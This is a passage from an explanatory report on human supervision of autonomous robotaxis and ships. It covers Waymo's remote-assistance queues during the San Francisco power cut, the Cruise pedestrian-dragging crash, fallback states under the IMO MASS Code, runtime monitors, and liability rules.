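| Departure from the plan | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **20** | **100** | **65** |

The turn to starboard reduces the collision-risk penalty by 85 points compared with the original route, the largest difference between the two. The largest difference from a turn to port is 40 points, for obeying the rules. These scores are of little use to an officer, so the software translates each penalty into familiar terms. It might report that turning to starboard keeps the ships farther apart at their closest point, and that turning to port would break Rule 14, which covers head-on meetings.

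The comparison with the original route is always available. For the other comparison, the software looks for the manoeuvre it rates best within a given type, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. In the study, the researchers chose the type. The software also simulates the next stretch of the voyage so that the explanation appears before the ship begins to turn.

This method has two limitations that matter for supervision. First, it reports only the ways in which the proposal is better. The officer in the example would not learn that keeping the original route avoids a 15-point penalty for departing from the plan. That omission is trivial here, but in a close decision the officer might need the arguments for the alternative. Second, the explanation uses the same penalties as the planner. If the planner has no penalty for passing close to a diver's flag, the explanation will omit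 the diver and read just as fluently when the route is dangerous.

### Did the explanations improve decisions?

Jose and colleagues tested their display on four experienced deck officers, who held or had held certificates for senior posts. Each officer watched four videos of simulated encounters, two with one other ship and two with several, and decided whether to accept the planned manoeuvre or take over. The officers could pause and rewind the videos. Afterwards, they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions and answered others in their own words.

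They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the planner's reasons and for supervising it. They also liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, partly because the display lacked the charts, radar tools and camera views they would normally have.

All four officers accepted the planned manoeuvre in each of the simpler encounters. One said the planned path in the first was clear enough that they "didn't pay much attention to the explanations". In the encounters with several ships, three of the four rejected the manoeuvre when two ships approached head-on, and one rejected it when ships were crossing from different directions.

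The experiment can't establish whether the explanations improved decisions, because every officer saw explanations in every trial. The researchers also didn't score the decisions as right or wrong, and with a sample of only 16, scores would have meant little. The planner knew the exact positions of the other ships, so the experiment didn't test whether officers would notice when the machine had those wrong, which is one of a supervisor's main jobs. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

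The evidence on workload is also indirect. The researchers conclude that explanations made supervision more demanding, but they base this on a question about how explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly. One officer thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Reading them probably takes extra time in a simple encounter and may save time in a complicated one, but nobody in this study had to react under time pressure.

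Larger experiments on transparency are more encouraging. In 2022 Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments from several safety-critical fields. They found that showing people more of what the automation was doing tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, at least when people were supervising a system or responding to its proposals. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Most such displays show what the system has detected and its planned actions, so a supervisor may notice if it has missed a boat. A contrastive explanation also gives reasons, but there is much less evidence that reasons improve decisions.

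A good test of explanations would include some bad proposed manoeuvres. Suppose explanations make officers accept 98% of good manoeuvres instead of 90%, but also 70% of bad ones instead of 50%. The officers would feel more confident, but whether the change in their decisions is an improvement depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Ratings of usefulness can't distinguish this outcome from one in which officers become better at telling good manoeuvres from bad.

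Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to keep the planned path and detected ships on the screen at all times and to offer reasons on request. Jose and colleagues suggest something similar, since the officers in their study disagreed about when explanations should appear. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state, for instance from brain activity, and adjusts how much it explains. This could help a tired operator, but if its estimate were wrong, the display could hide a detail at the wrong moment, so the supervisor would have another automated system to watch.

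The three officers who rejected the plan for the two head-on ships mostly wanted to call the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre, even one that departed from the usual rules, but the display didn't offer that option. A supervisor who can only accept a plan or take over the rudder can't do this, so a remote operations centre needs a way to talk to nearby ships as well as to its own.

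## How many vehicles or ships can one person supervise?

Moving supervisors out of vehicles saves a company little money unless each supervisor can oversee several vehicles. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour (an invented figure) and oversees one car, that car costs about as much to run as a taxi with a driver. With 40 cars per supervisor, supervision costs 75 cents per car per hour.

Agents tend to correct a smaller share of errors as the number of vehicles per person rises, because an agent who is busy with one car can't help another. Assigning more vehicles to each agent saves the company money every day, but the loss of safety may appear only on the rare day when many vehicles need help at once.

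### Waymo's 70 agents

The best public figure is in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Keeping one agent on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people's work, so keeping 70 on duty takes about 300 people.

Requests go to whoever is free, as in a call centre, so the workload depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that Waymo and the other six companies kept their request rates private.

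Waymo's mileage gives a rough upper limit on how often its cars request help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drive more than 4 million miles in that time, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. If every answer took a minute and no agent ever paused, the agents could answer one request every 5.7 miles. On that assumption the true rate is lower, but it could be anything from once a trip to once a week.

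The fleet has grown since February. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 3,900 cars in June and about 4,500 in November. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report from the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because, it says, better software has already reduced the number of requests per mile.

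### How busy are the agents?

The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes:

*busy agents* = *requests per hour* × *handling time in hours*

If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute, then 3,000 × 1/60 = 50 agents are busy on average. The request rate and the time per request are assumptions.

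With 70 agents on duty, 20 would be free on average. Some slack is necessary because requests don't arrive evenly. Telephone engineers have a formula, called Erlang C, for how often callers have to wait when they call independently and at random. For 70 agents and one-minute requests, it gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Agents busy on average | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
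|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 3,900 | 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| More than 4,200 | All 70 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

When requests rise by only 30%, waits go from rare to common, so a fleet can appear well staffed until shortly before its agents fall behind.

Erlang C assumes that cars' requests are independent of each other, which is false when one event, such as a power cut, affects many cars at once. If such an event tripled the requests to 9,000 an hour, the 70 agents could answer 4,200 in the first hour, leaving 4,800 waiting. If the agents took these in order, the newest would wait more than another hour.

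That simple calculation overstates the queue, since 4,800 is more than the number of cars. A car sends no new requests while it is stopped waiting for an answer. If each moving car sends three requests an hour, the queue stops growing when only 1,400 cars are moving, because they send the 4,200 requests an hour that the agents can handle. The other 1,600 cars are stopped, with an average wait of about 22 minutes. The fleet reaches roughly this state within an hour and needs about 50 minutes to recover after the request rate returns to normal.

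### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

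Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis in the state. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting for them at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

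City officials describe a more serious emergency. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from a fire on Grant Avenue, and he kept texting for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's Handling of Waymo Crisis* (2026). The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

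Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The average was about two stops per car. Both SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by counting stops as cars. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

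More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. These figures don't show how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. When city supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long the stops lasted.

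The assumed rates fit the event fairly well. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had needed one confirmation, and the requests had arrived evenly over the six hours before the suspension, about 1,200 extra requests an hour would have kept 20 more agents busy, for a total of 70. Any bunching would then have caused a queue. This is only a consistency check, because many crossings probably needed no confirmation and the figure of 70 agents dates from two months later.

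Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. The timeline supports this. Making cars wait for confirmation does little harm when a few of them meet one broken signal, but Waymo kept this rule as the fleet grew, without enough agents to answer hundreds of cars in a blackout.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has reduced the number of requests for remote assistance that its cars will make during a power cut. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about why the traffic signals are dark. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that with such a message cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)).

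This change is probably more effective than adding agents, because it removes the requests that caused the queue, but it also removes a human check. Little is lost if agents almost always answered "go", but outsiders can't judge that unless Waymo publishes how often they answered "wait". The change also applies only to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood might prompt the cars to send requests about something else.

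An alert now warns Waymo's staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In December it would probably have sounded at about 5 p.m., less than an hour before the suspension. An alert based on the power cut itself could have sounded at noon, when Waymo's cars had already detected dark signals and the company had five hours to prepare.

The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to directly receive their notices to avoid an area. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but did not say how many staff it had added or when its capacity would increase.

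### One operator and several ships

Remote operations centres for ships mostly have one operator per vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues, although the industry expects one person or a small team to supervise many. There is little evidence that this will work. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Erik Veitch and colleagues (2024), which gave operators 20 or 60 seconds to respond and compared supervising one vessel with supervising three. Operators performed worse with three, and lacking decision-support software made the effect of having less time worse.

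Comparing one vessel with three doesn't show where the limit is. Two might be almost as easy to supervise as one, and a better display might make three manageable. Even 60 seconds is short for a ship in open water, so three vessels might be less of a burden there. Still, Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

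An operator who watches several ships has less time to follow each one. If two ships need help at the same moment, and the operator spends five minutes on the first and then three minutes working out what is happening to the second, the second ship waits eight minutes before the operator can act. The masters in Wróbel's survey had an average of 8.1 minutes available in their most stressful calls.

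The chance of such a clash grows quickly with the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs its operator 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one of three ships needs help, the probability that at least one of the other two also does is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With ten ships, it is 37%.

Ships on the same coast can have problems at the same time, however. A fog bank can put several of them outside their operational design domains within minutes, just as the power cut affected hundreds of cars. An operator with three ships in different seas may have an easier job than one with three ships in the same strait, though the second operator would know the local traffic better.

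### Preparing for the peak

A company could employ enough agents to handle the worst hour. At the assumed rates, 9,000 requests an hour would keep 150 agents busy, but 100 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The company could instead keep a reserve of office staff who can help at short notice. It would have to train them in advance. Waymo, for example, certifies its agents for each type of request and recertifies them every six months.

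With the same number of operators, ships wait for help less often if any operator can help any ship. Suppose three operators supervise nine ships. If each operator has three ships, then when a ship needs help, its operator will be busy about 10% of the time, as before. If the operators share all nine, the ship has to wait only when at least three of the other eight also need help, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

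The drawback of sharing is that an operator who could be called to any of nine ships knows less about each of them. Sharing works better for a robotaxi's request for help with a blocked lane, which an agent can usually understand in seconds, than for a developing situation at sea. It also gives little protection when a common-cause event keeps all the operators busy at once. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

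Ranking requests can reduce the harm a queue causes, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. In the overloaded fleet above, one of the 70 agents finishes a one-minute task about every second, so a request moved to the front is answered almost at once, while the average car waits 22 minutes. A car in the path of an ambulance should go first, and a question about whether a seat is clean can wait for hours.

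The requests themselves don't always show which car to help first. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If ten are stuck in a line, helping the last one first achieves nothing, and a system that handles each car separately can't identify the first one as the priority. People outside the company sometimes have the best information. The dispatcher who waited on hold for 53 minutes may well have known which car to move. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

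A stricter remedy is to limit the fleet to what the agents can handle in a surge. The largest fleet they can support is

*vehicles* = *agents* ÷ (*peak requests per vehicle per hour* × *handling time in hours*)

If each car sends three requests an hour and each request takes one minute, 70 agents can support at most 1,400 cars, less than half of Waymo's fleet in February. If the event affects only one city and cars elsewhere continue to send one request an hour, 70 agents can support a fleet of 3,000, as long as no more than 600 of the cars are in the affected city. San Francisco had 829 cars over the course of the day.

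Better software makes such a limit more necessary, though this is easy to miss in averages. If improvements cut ordinary requests to one per car every seven hours, a fleet of 20,000 cars would keep only about 48 agents busy, and the company could reasonably decide that 70 were enough. But if an unfamiliar event still made each affected car request help three times an hour, 70 agents could handle only about 470 cars in the affected area, fewer than before, although the fleet would be almost seven times as large.

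The average ratio of cars to agents is therefore a poor measure of whether a company is ready to expand. A regulator could learn more from a drill in which the company simulates a surge in requests for help in its busiest city and measures how long the cars wait for an agent. The drill should include a failure of the mobile network, because a power cut can also disable phone masts, and then the cars can't reach any agents, however many are on duty.

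## What should the machine do when no person can answer in time?

A power cut that disables phone masts cuts robotaxis off from their remote agents, and a ship can lose its link to shore behind a headland. Even when the link works, people may respond too slowly. A remote agent needs seconds to answer, and a sleeping master needs minutes to reach the bridge. In San Francisco in October 2023, for example, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian 0.78 seconds after she fell into its lane.

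Supervision therefore needs a backup that works without a person, which the fallback state is meant to provide. In the San Francisco crash, the manoeuvre meant to reach that state injured the pedestrian further.

### A ship loses its link

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets out a sequence of responses for when no person can answer in time. Suppose an uncrewed container ship 100 metres long is steering itself at 8 knots along a channel 200 metres wide. An operator ashore watches it through a mobile network and a satellite link.

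When the mobile network fails, the satellite link should carry all the traffic, because under the Code a single failure should not reduce the connection's capacity. But the ship now has no backup link, so the operator gets an alert. Then heavy rain weakens the satellite signal. The video freezes, and only position reports and short commands get through. Remote steering is now outside its operational design domain. If the ship's approved envelope allows it to navigate the channel when the operator can only send new waypoints, the ship continues in a degraded state.

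Next the satellite link fails too. If the envelope requires someone who can intervene in the channel, the ship is now outside it and must enter a fallback state. The software must first confirm that the link is really lost. The longer it waits to do so, the farther the ship travels unsupervised, which at 8 knots is about 40 metres in 10 seconds and 250 metres in a minute. But if the wait were too short, every brief dropout would trigger the fallback.

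The designers must define the fallback response in advance, including how the ship leaves it, and must be able to test it. Here, the ship slows to 4 knots, travels one nautical mile in 15 minutes to reach wider water, and holds position there. The ship should also be able to notify the operator, which is difficult when the fault is in the link. The operator's console must therefore raise its own alarm when the ship's messages stop.

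If a dredger is blocking the wider water, the ship can't complete this response and follows a contingency plan. It might drop anchor and warn nearby vessels by radio while its owner sends a tug. If the link returns, the operator still needs time to understand the situation, so the ship shouldn't hand over control as soon as messages resume.

Whether losing both links triggers a fallback depends on how the envelope is written. If the envelope allowed the ship to use the channel without a supervisor, losing both links would only be a degraded state. An owner could therefore make fallbacks rarer, without making the ship any safer, by getting a more permissive envelope approved.

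### Stop, anchor, hold position or continue?

Under the Code, the designers and the national authority that approves the ship choose the fallback state. The IMO asks that the fallback state avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and that it not create an intolerable risk. None of the obvious choices works in every situation.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can go wrong |
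|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | Open water and time to drift | Near shoals, or in a current |
| Anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, and room to swing | In a channel, or over cables and pipelines |
| Hold position | Working thrusters and a correct position | In strong wind, or with a false satellite position |
| Continue slowly | Working sensors, steering and engine | In heavy traffic, or when one of these has failed |

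Stopping the engine in the channel would soon put the ship aground. A ship 20 metres wide in the middle of the channel has 90 metres of water on each side. A cross-current of one knot would carry it that far in about three minutes, and the rudder has little effect once the ship has lost speed.

An anchor would hold the ship, but on 75 metres of chain its stern could swing up to 175 metres from the anchor, well beyond both edges of the channel. Holding position avoids the swing but still blocks other ships. Continuing to wider water is probably best if the ship has lost only its link, but may be the worst choice if it has also lost its radar.

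The right fallback therefore depends on where the ship is and what has failed. Under the Code, the owner should define the conditions for each phase of the voyage and, if there are several fallback states, the order in which the ship tries them.

Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and continuing to sail aren't independent if they rely on the same engines and position receiver, since a power failure would rule out both. An anchor that drops under its own weight would still work. The IMO also wants ships to be able to anchor automatically or by remote command during a fallback.

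A fallback plan that works for one ship may not work when many ships follow it at once. If a satellite outage sends every autonomous ship in a channel to the same patch of wider water, they will get in each other's way while nobody ashore can direct them.

### Stop in the lane or pull over?

A car can stop within seconds and won't drift, but traffic behind it arrives much faster than at sea. Road rules call its fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the SAE standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Some other action might carry less risk.

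Suppose a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 mph, the driver needs about 26 metres to stop, so a car stopped in its lane on a straight city street is mostly a nuisance. At 67 mph, the driver needs about 109 metres. If the car has stopped round a bend where the driver can see only 80 metres ahead, the driver will hit it unless they can swerve.

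Pulling over gets the car out of the way of traffic, but the car has to keep moving while it does so, and its sensors have to work well enough to detect what is beside it.

| Situation | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera fails on a quiet city street | Usually better | May cross a cycle lane |
| Battery is failing on a motorway with a hard shoulder | Exposed to fast traffic | Better while the steering works |
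| Side sensors fail on a motorway | Exposed to fast traffic | May hit a vehicle alongside |
| Car has stopped on a level crossing | Dangerous | Must at least clear the tracks |
| Car has just hit something it can't identify | Usually better | May drive over what it hit |

The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco was in the last of these situations, and it pulled over.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets beside a human-driven Nissan. Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash.

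A woman had stepped onto the crossing ahead against her signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

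Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her completely, the robotaxi would have had to command its brakes at the moment she landed, 6.6 metres from the point of impact. But its sensors had already tracked her for more than half a minute, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software didn't account for collisions between other road users.

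By Exponent's figures, a brake command up to 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have been early enough to avoid the second collision, assuming she fell in the same place. This seems to conflict with Exponent's statement that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. The software had less than a second to respond to the hazard only because it had not responded to the events leading up to it.

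What happened next was the fallback:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 seconds | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The car detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
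| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone as far as 100 feet if the mismatch had not stopped it.

After a collision, Cruise's software could either make an emergency stop or move the car to the outermost lane. It chose to move because it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the misclassified collision. Exponent found no broken hardware. It wrote that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

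No supervisor could have vetoed the manoeuvre, because the car paused for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for remote staff, and suggests that Cruise may have been under pressure to keep its cars from blocking traffic after some had been stranded earlier. Waiting half a minute after a collision would have delayed some traffic but given staff time to look. This only works if somebody is free to answer, but collisions are rare enough that staff could handle these requests before any others.

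Koopman also thinks that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. That is plausible even though the pause was so short, because a driver who had just braked for a collision would still have had a foot on the pedal.

The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came more than six hours later.

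By the time Cruise met regulators that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The company played or tried to play the full video, though there were connection problems in three meetings, and didn't mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that the law firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. The technical facts depend less on the law firm's impartiality because they come mostly from the car's logs, although Cruise blacked out many passages of Exponent's report before releasing it.

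California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In the recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise described the defect as the vehicles pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Cruise's fallback depended on identifying exactly what kind of collision had happened. Another approach is to make the fallback as simple as possible. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s, a complex controller drives the vehicle while a runtime monitor checks its commands. If a command would take the vehicle outside defined safe bounds, the monitor rejects it and a much simpler controller takes over.

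Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 15² / (2 × 7), or about 16.1 metres, to stop. Ten times a second, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time if it followed the complex controller for another tenth of a second, in which it would travel 1.5 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Distance after another 0.1 seconds | Monitor's decision |
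|---|---|---|
| 20.0 metres | 18.5 metres | Allow |
| 18.5 metres | 17.0 metres | Allow |
| 17.0 metres | 15.5 metres | Reject and brake |

The car stops with about 0.9 metres to spare. Engineers can prove that this always works under the stated assumptions. If the car can stop now, and the monitor allows only commands that leave the car able to stop at the next check, it will be able to stop at every later check too. The proof doesn't depend on what the complex controller does, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

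This protection can fail if its assumptions are wrong. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 56 metres to stop. The monitor also needs a correct distance to the obstacle, so a sensor fault can mislead both it and the main controller. Ships are harder to protect in this way because they take minutes to stop, and the backup controller can't stop a ship safely if it would then drift onto a shoal.

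A runtime monitor also guards only against dangers that somebody has defined. A monitor that checked the distance to obstacles ahead would probably have allowed the Cruise car's pullover, because the road ahead was clear and the woman was underneath. The check that ended the dragging compared the wheels' rotation and didn't identify a person. A cruder rule, that the car must not move after hitting something until a person has looked, would have protected her sooner without requiring the software to work out where she was.

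The out-of-distribution detectors described earlier look for anything unfamiliar rather than specific dangers. Christensen and colleagues propose one for ships that compares the current scene with the vessel's earlier experience. It can catch dangers that a list would miss, but without the proof that is possible for listed dangers. It might react to an odd but harmless sunset and miss a dangerous scene that looks ordinary.

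### When can a person override the machine?

Software that can act without a person can also act against that person's wishes. A draft of the MASS Code, quoted by Christensen and colleagues, said that a person must be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The version the IMO adopted requires that ability from any location "where control of navigation can be exercised". The new wording allows for the fact that nobody ashore can override a ship whose link has failed.

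The Code's requirement for an independent override matters most when the navigation computer freezes. A bridge button that only sends a message to that computer would then be useless, but a separate circuit to the rudder would still work. A control that is simple to use in an emergency is also easy to activate by accident, so the display has to show clearly whether a person or the computer is steering.

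When several people are involved, their orders can also conflict. An officer on board might order a turn to starboard while an operator ashore orders one to port. Under the Code's chapter on remote operations, only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show which location has it. The ship must also stay under control during a transfer.

In a simple handover, the current controller releases the ship and the next one accepts it. But a centre that has lost power can't release the ship, and the Code also requires safe transfer during such a failure. The ship therefore needs a rule for passing control without a release, for example to a second centre after a set time without contact from the first. That rule has to be hard to abuse, or someone could take over a ship by jamming its link to the first centre.

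### When should the machine refuse?

Automatic emergency braking already acts against the driver's apparent wishes when it brakes a car whose driver is still pressing the accelerator. Whether it should depends on how likely the machine is to be right and on what a wrong refusal would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the obstacle is real, *H* the harm from hitting it, and *R* the harm from refusing to drive on when nothing is there. Refusing does less harm on average if

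*qH* > (1 − *q*)*R*, or *q* > *R* / (*H* + *R*)

Suppose *H* is 100. On an empty road, an unnecessary stop does little harm, so *R* might be 1, and the car should brake if it is more than about 1% sure. If a lorry is close behind, *R* might be 300, and the car should brake only if it is more than 75% sure. The same calculation supports refusing dangerous commands when the car is standing still, because staying put is usually harmless. Some cars already limit power when a driver presses the accelerator hard with a wall just ahead, because the driver has probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

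A machine can detect an obstacle correctly and still respond to it wrongly. If a car is trapped between the barriers of a level crossing, the driver should break through one before the train arrives, but an emergency braking system that treats the barrier only as an obstacle would hold the car on the tracks. Many cars therefore let the driver cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator hard, even though a panicking driver may do the same by mistake.

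On a ship, there is usually time to consult a person before the machine acts. The machine could warn an officer that a course leads onto a shoal and require a second confirmation. Refusing the course outright would be dangerous, because masters sometimes run a sinking ship aground on purpose to save the people and cargo aboard.

The case for refusing is stronger when the command may not come from the rightful operator. The IMO wants a separate mechanism that can cut off the communications and control of a remote operations centre that attackers have compromised. The ship should then enter a fallback state, or accept control from another location, until someone has verified that the centre is secure. The cutoff would also lock out a genuine operator still at the console.

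## What does the law require, and who answers for a failure?

Even if a ship cuts off a control centre that attackers have taken over, or a car rejects its driver's command, somebody must answer for what happens next. At sea this has traditionally been the master, who is responsible for the ship even while asleep. The MASS Code keeps that rule for ships that steer themselves. On the road, by contrast, some countries now hold a company responsible for how a driverless car drives.

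### What the MASS Code expects of people

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so its provisions describe what owners and governments "should" do. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

Under paragraph 8.7 of the Code, on human oversight, the people who manage the ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the system reports, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. The IMO Maritime Safety Committee's reason is that operating such a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so these people should "always be able and prepared" to take over the autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. In effect, this turns the first premise of the argument for supervision into a rule, though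 the Code doesn't list the limitations or cite evidence for them.

Two further provisions of the Code make the duty more realistic. Before taking over, a person should have "ample time" and enough information to establish situation awareness. A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. The Code gives no figure for "ample time", so the owner and the national authority that approves the ship have to decide case by case how much is enough.

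Under Chapter 14, only one master should be responsible for a ship at any moment, although several may take turns during a voyage. The master may work ashore if nobody is on board, but should otherwise be on the ship. Read literally, this means an owner who sends two technicians out to repair an uncrewed ship should send a master with them.

Remote operators should meet at least the standards of the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) and have extra training in remote work. National authorities may count time in a remote operations centre as sea service when operators renew their certificates. An operator could therefore stay certified for years without going to sea, and Bainbridge feared that manual skills would disappear in this way.

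The Code is less definite about workload. It recommends designing watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive, without specifying a method. A centre that operates several ships should have a separate crewing document for each ship and an approved plan for sharing the watches. If an operator has approval to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. Chapter 14 sets no maximum number of ships for an operator or a master.

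### Can a ship be autonomous if someone must always be ready?

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that the oversight rule seems to contradict the Code's definition of "autonomous", which refers to equipment that works without human intervention. Friedman doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under this rule.

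The Code applies the word "autonomous" to single functions, so a collision-avoidance system can be autonomous while an officer stands ready to override it. This mostly resolves the contradiction. But Friedman's doubt is justified for the ship as a whole, because a ship that always needs someone ready to step in isn't independent of people, even if nobody touches the controls for a month.

Friedman interpreted a draft's crewing rules as requiring people on board. Under the adopted text, the crewing document states whether crew or remote operators fill each post, so a ship can sail with no one on board if the national authority agrees.

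Friedman is also concerned that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something people cause, so a spill caused by software might not count. This seems unlikely to let an owner escape responsibility, because the convention's definition includes substances that people introduce indirectly, and a company that sends a ship to sea under software control has arguably done that if the ship causes a spill.

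### When will the Code become binding?

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for making the voluntary Code mandatory. At its December 2026 session, the Maritime Safety Committee is due to set up a working group on an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. Work on the mandatory version is to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

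These dates may slip. In *IMO MSC 111* (2026), DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, describes 2032 as the earliest possible date and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timeline. Governments can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the master's duties could become binding before anyone has enough data to know whether masters can carry them out.

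### The first global rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The new regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

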